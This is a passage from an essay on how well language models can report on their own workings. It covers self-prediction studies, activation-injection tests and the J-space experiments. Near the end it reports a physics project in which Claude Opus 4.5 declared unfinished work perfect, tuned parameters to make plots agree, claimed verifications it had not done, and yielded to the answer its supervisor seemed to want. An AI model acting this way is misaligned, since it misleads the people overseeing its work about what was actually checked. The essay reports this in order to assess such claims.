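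Finding a new causal link is a much longer task than writing a film review. If a model can't predict the review it will write, it is unlikely to predict what it would find after a week of researching Raynaud's with a search tool.

### A model and its near twin

A model might predict its own behavior better than another model can simply because the two models are so different. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, addressed this by comparing models with very similar ones. They tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion weights, including some that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

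Their first experiment used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "the keys are here" and "the keys is here". A model's knowledge shows directly in the probabilities it gives the two sentences:

Δ = log P(first sentence) − log P(second sentence)

The researchers also asked each model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one answer to the other. If models have access to their own knowledge, a model's stated preferences should match its own Δ more closely than they match the Δ of a very similar model.

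Both the models' statements and their probabilities were good at identifying grammatical sentences, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. A model's statements predicted its twin's probabilities about as well as its own. A second experiment, in which models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result. It held even for random strings of words, where no correct answer could have made all the models agree.

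Song and colleagues point out that *Looking Inward* used models specially trained to predict their own behavior and did not control for how similar the models were. They also acknowledge that failing to find introspection in open models doesn't rule it out in larger, closed ones.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. In both, models without special training showed little sign of describing themselves more accurately than an outsider could. They improved at predicting short answers after training on thousands of checked examples. Nobody could give a model similar training on whether it can make discoveries, because thousands of examples with known answers don't exist.

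### Sums and injected thoughts

Models can also misdescribe how they have just done something. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic compared Claude's explanation of how it added two numbers with what its network had computed. Claude said it had added the ones, carried and then added the tens, as children learn to do at school, but the network had reached the sum in another way. Claude could have learned the school method from the many texts that explain it, but no text describes what happens inside its layers. Psychologists have known for decades that people do something similar, often making up explanations of their own behaviour.

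Anthropic published more encouraging results the same year. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity in Claude's network as it read text in capital letters, subtracted the pattern for ordinary text, and added the difference to the network's activity during an unrelated conversation. He had told Claude that someone might inject a "thought" in this way and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude immediately reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting, before it had written anything that could have revealed the answer.

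With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the models almost never reported one when there was none. If a model reports an injected concept in 20% of the trials with an injection and 1% of those without, the formula above shows that a report would raise a 50% prior probability of injection to about 95%. The absence of a report would be much weaker evidence, because the model misses four injections in five. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable" and warns that Claude may have invented the rest of what it wrote in these trials, such as how intense the thought felt.

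In another of his tests, researchers inserted the word "bread" into Claude's side of a conversation where it made no sense. When asked, Claude said the word was an accident. But when they also injected the activity pattern for "bread" into its earlier processing, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its internal state, which is a kind of access, but the second answer was still false.

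Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that the injection tests may show less than they seem to, because a model might notice only that something is odd, not that anyone has altered its activity. They added trials in which they left the network alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, which had reproduced Claude's pattern of results in the original test, often reported injected thoughts in these trials too. When the researchers offered "someone manipulated the text" as a third option, the models still couldn't tell the two kinds of trial apart. The researchers could not run the test on the version of Claude that Lindsey had used.

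As they point out, a program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity rose above a threshold would often be right, without representing what the network was doing. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) found that detecting an alteration may indeed be easy. They altered a network's activity while it read one of nine sentences, then asked the model which sentence it was. OLMo 3, an ordinary base model that had finished pretraining, named the right one 89.6% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

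A simple statistical program that read the network's activity at the end of the prompt found the sentence 99.1% of the time. Even on an untrained network with random weights, it found the sentence 37.2% of the time. The alteration therefore leaves an obvious trace, and reporting it requires no broad view of the network's workings. The result was also fragile, since the model's accuracy fell from 89.6% to 37.7% when the researchers altered a slightly later layer.

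Training can improve this skill, as it did with self-prediction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a study in which a small amount of fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, with no false alarms, on concepts that were not in the fine-tuning data.

### The part that Claude can report

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a study of which parts of Claude's internal activity it can put into words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the network's activity affects its final layer, from which it produces words. They averaged this over later positions in the text and over 1,000 prompts:

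*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_layer

Here *h*_layer is the list of numbers that represents the network's state at one layer, and *h*_final is the corresponding list at the last layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains that the averaging picks out patterns that make Claude generally ready to use a word, even if it doesn't do so in a given conversation. The researchers call this set of patterns the J-space.

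Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes two experiments on Claude. In one, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport silently and found the pattern for "soccer" in its internal activity. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", Claude said it had been thinking of rugby. In the other, Claude completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared before Claude answered, although neither the sentence nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered six instead of eight.

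The researchers had searched for patterns that influence what Claude might say, so Claude's ability to report them is not very surprising. The spider experiment is more informative because it shows that Claude also uses these patterns in reasoning it doesn't write down. Removing the J-space reduced its performance on multi-step problems almost to zero. If Claude ever joined two facts about Raynaud's and fish oil without writing the steps, it might therefore be able to name viscosity as the connection.

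But the J-space can hold only a few dozen concepts at once, and more than nine tenths of the network's activity lies outside it. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, Claude wrongly named French as the language of a Spanish passage, yet continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The activity that kept it writing in Spanish was evidently outside the J-space. Anthropic found that Claude has more trouble reporting patterns there.

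Claude may be able to report a concept it is using at the moment. But its ability to find new links depends on how all its weights would respond to problems nobody has given it yet, and none of these experiments suggests that a model can inspect that.

### When Claude said the work was finished

Models that make modest statements about what models can do are often too confident about their own work. Schwartz ran into this in December 2025, before BootLoops, when he supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation involving the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the debris when an electron and a positron collide. The usual approximations break down at one point in the C-parameter's distribution, and the project was to repair the prediction there. He communicated with Claude only through written prompts and did not edit any files himself.

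Claude said it was ready for the second stage after finishing seven of the 14 tasks in the first. After three days it gave Schwartz a 20-page draft and told him it was perfect. When he read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree instead of looking for the errors. In a graph with an uncertainty band, it had left out one source of uncertainty because the variations looked too large, and then smoothed the curve.

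Claude also wrote that it had verified results when it hadn't checked them. When asked to confirm that its formulas agreed with simpler known cases, it produced documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper.

The most serious error was in the formula on which the rest of the paper depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. The transfer failed because nobody had rechecked the assumptions, and it looked so natural that Schwartz also missed the error at first and needed hours to confirm it. Once he told Claude which part was wrong and asked for a new derivation, Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results that depended on it.

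Cross-checking with GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's errors, and GPT solved the hardest integral. But in a few cases all three models overlooked the same missing terms, so their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent checks would be. Asking Claude to check again also turned up more mistakes, because it tended to stop after finding one, but if Schwartz pressed it for too long, it would give whatever answer he seemed to want. A scientist who keeps asking "are you sure?" therefore has to do the calculation to tell whether the reply reflects a better check or is only more agreeable.

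The finished paper contains a new theorem, and Schwartz considers it a valuable contribution. The project took two weeks, and he estimates that it would have taken him three to five months without AI. He also disagrees with the modest view of what models lack. He calls language models "profoundly creative" and thinks they lack *taste*, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing. That is one physicist's impression, but he formed it by checking a model's work line by line, while Claude's reply to the reader wasn't based on any such checking.

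### Which reports deserve weight

Claude's "verified" would have been more useful if Schwartz had known how often it was right. Suppose 90% of the formulas in a draft are correct, and a model approves 98% of the correct ones and 90% of the wrong ones. A formula it approves is then about 91% likely to be correct, barely above the 90% before the check. If it approved 95% of the correct formulas and only 20% of the wrong ones, an approved formula would be about 98% likely to be correct.

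Scientists can measure these rates by planting errors in a draft and counting how many the model finds. The planted errors should resemble real ones, because a model that catches a wrong sign may still miss a plausible formula borrowed from another problem. The rates would apply only to the model and kind of work tested.

A model's report about itself deserves weight if it is specific enough to check and the model's similar reports have usually been accurate. "I'm 80% sure that this drug raises the level of this protein" can qualify, and so can "I didn't run the last test", which anyone can compare with the log. Without such a record, a specific report may still be useful as a lead. For example, if a model names an earlier article as the source of an idea, a librarian can look it up.

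A model's denial that it had a source is much weaker evidence. In the dispute over ART, for instance, Claude might sincerely write that it had never come across Mestre's work. But the addition study shows that a model's account of how it reached a result can be wrong, and nothing in the injection tests suggests that a model can trace an idea to a particular training document. The training records and complete logs would be far better evidence.

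A model's general claims about what language models can ever do deserve the least weight. They cover future models with different weights, tools and training, which Claude couldn't learn about even from perfect access to its own workings. If a model gives a good argument for such a claim, the argument deserves as much weight as it would from a person. The same applies when a model claims that it can make discoveries. In either case, it is more useful to ask the model for a specific link, the evidence for each step and an experiment that could prove the link wrong.
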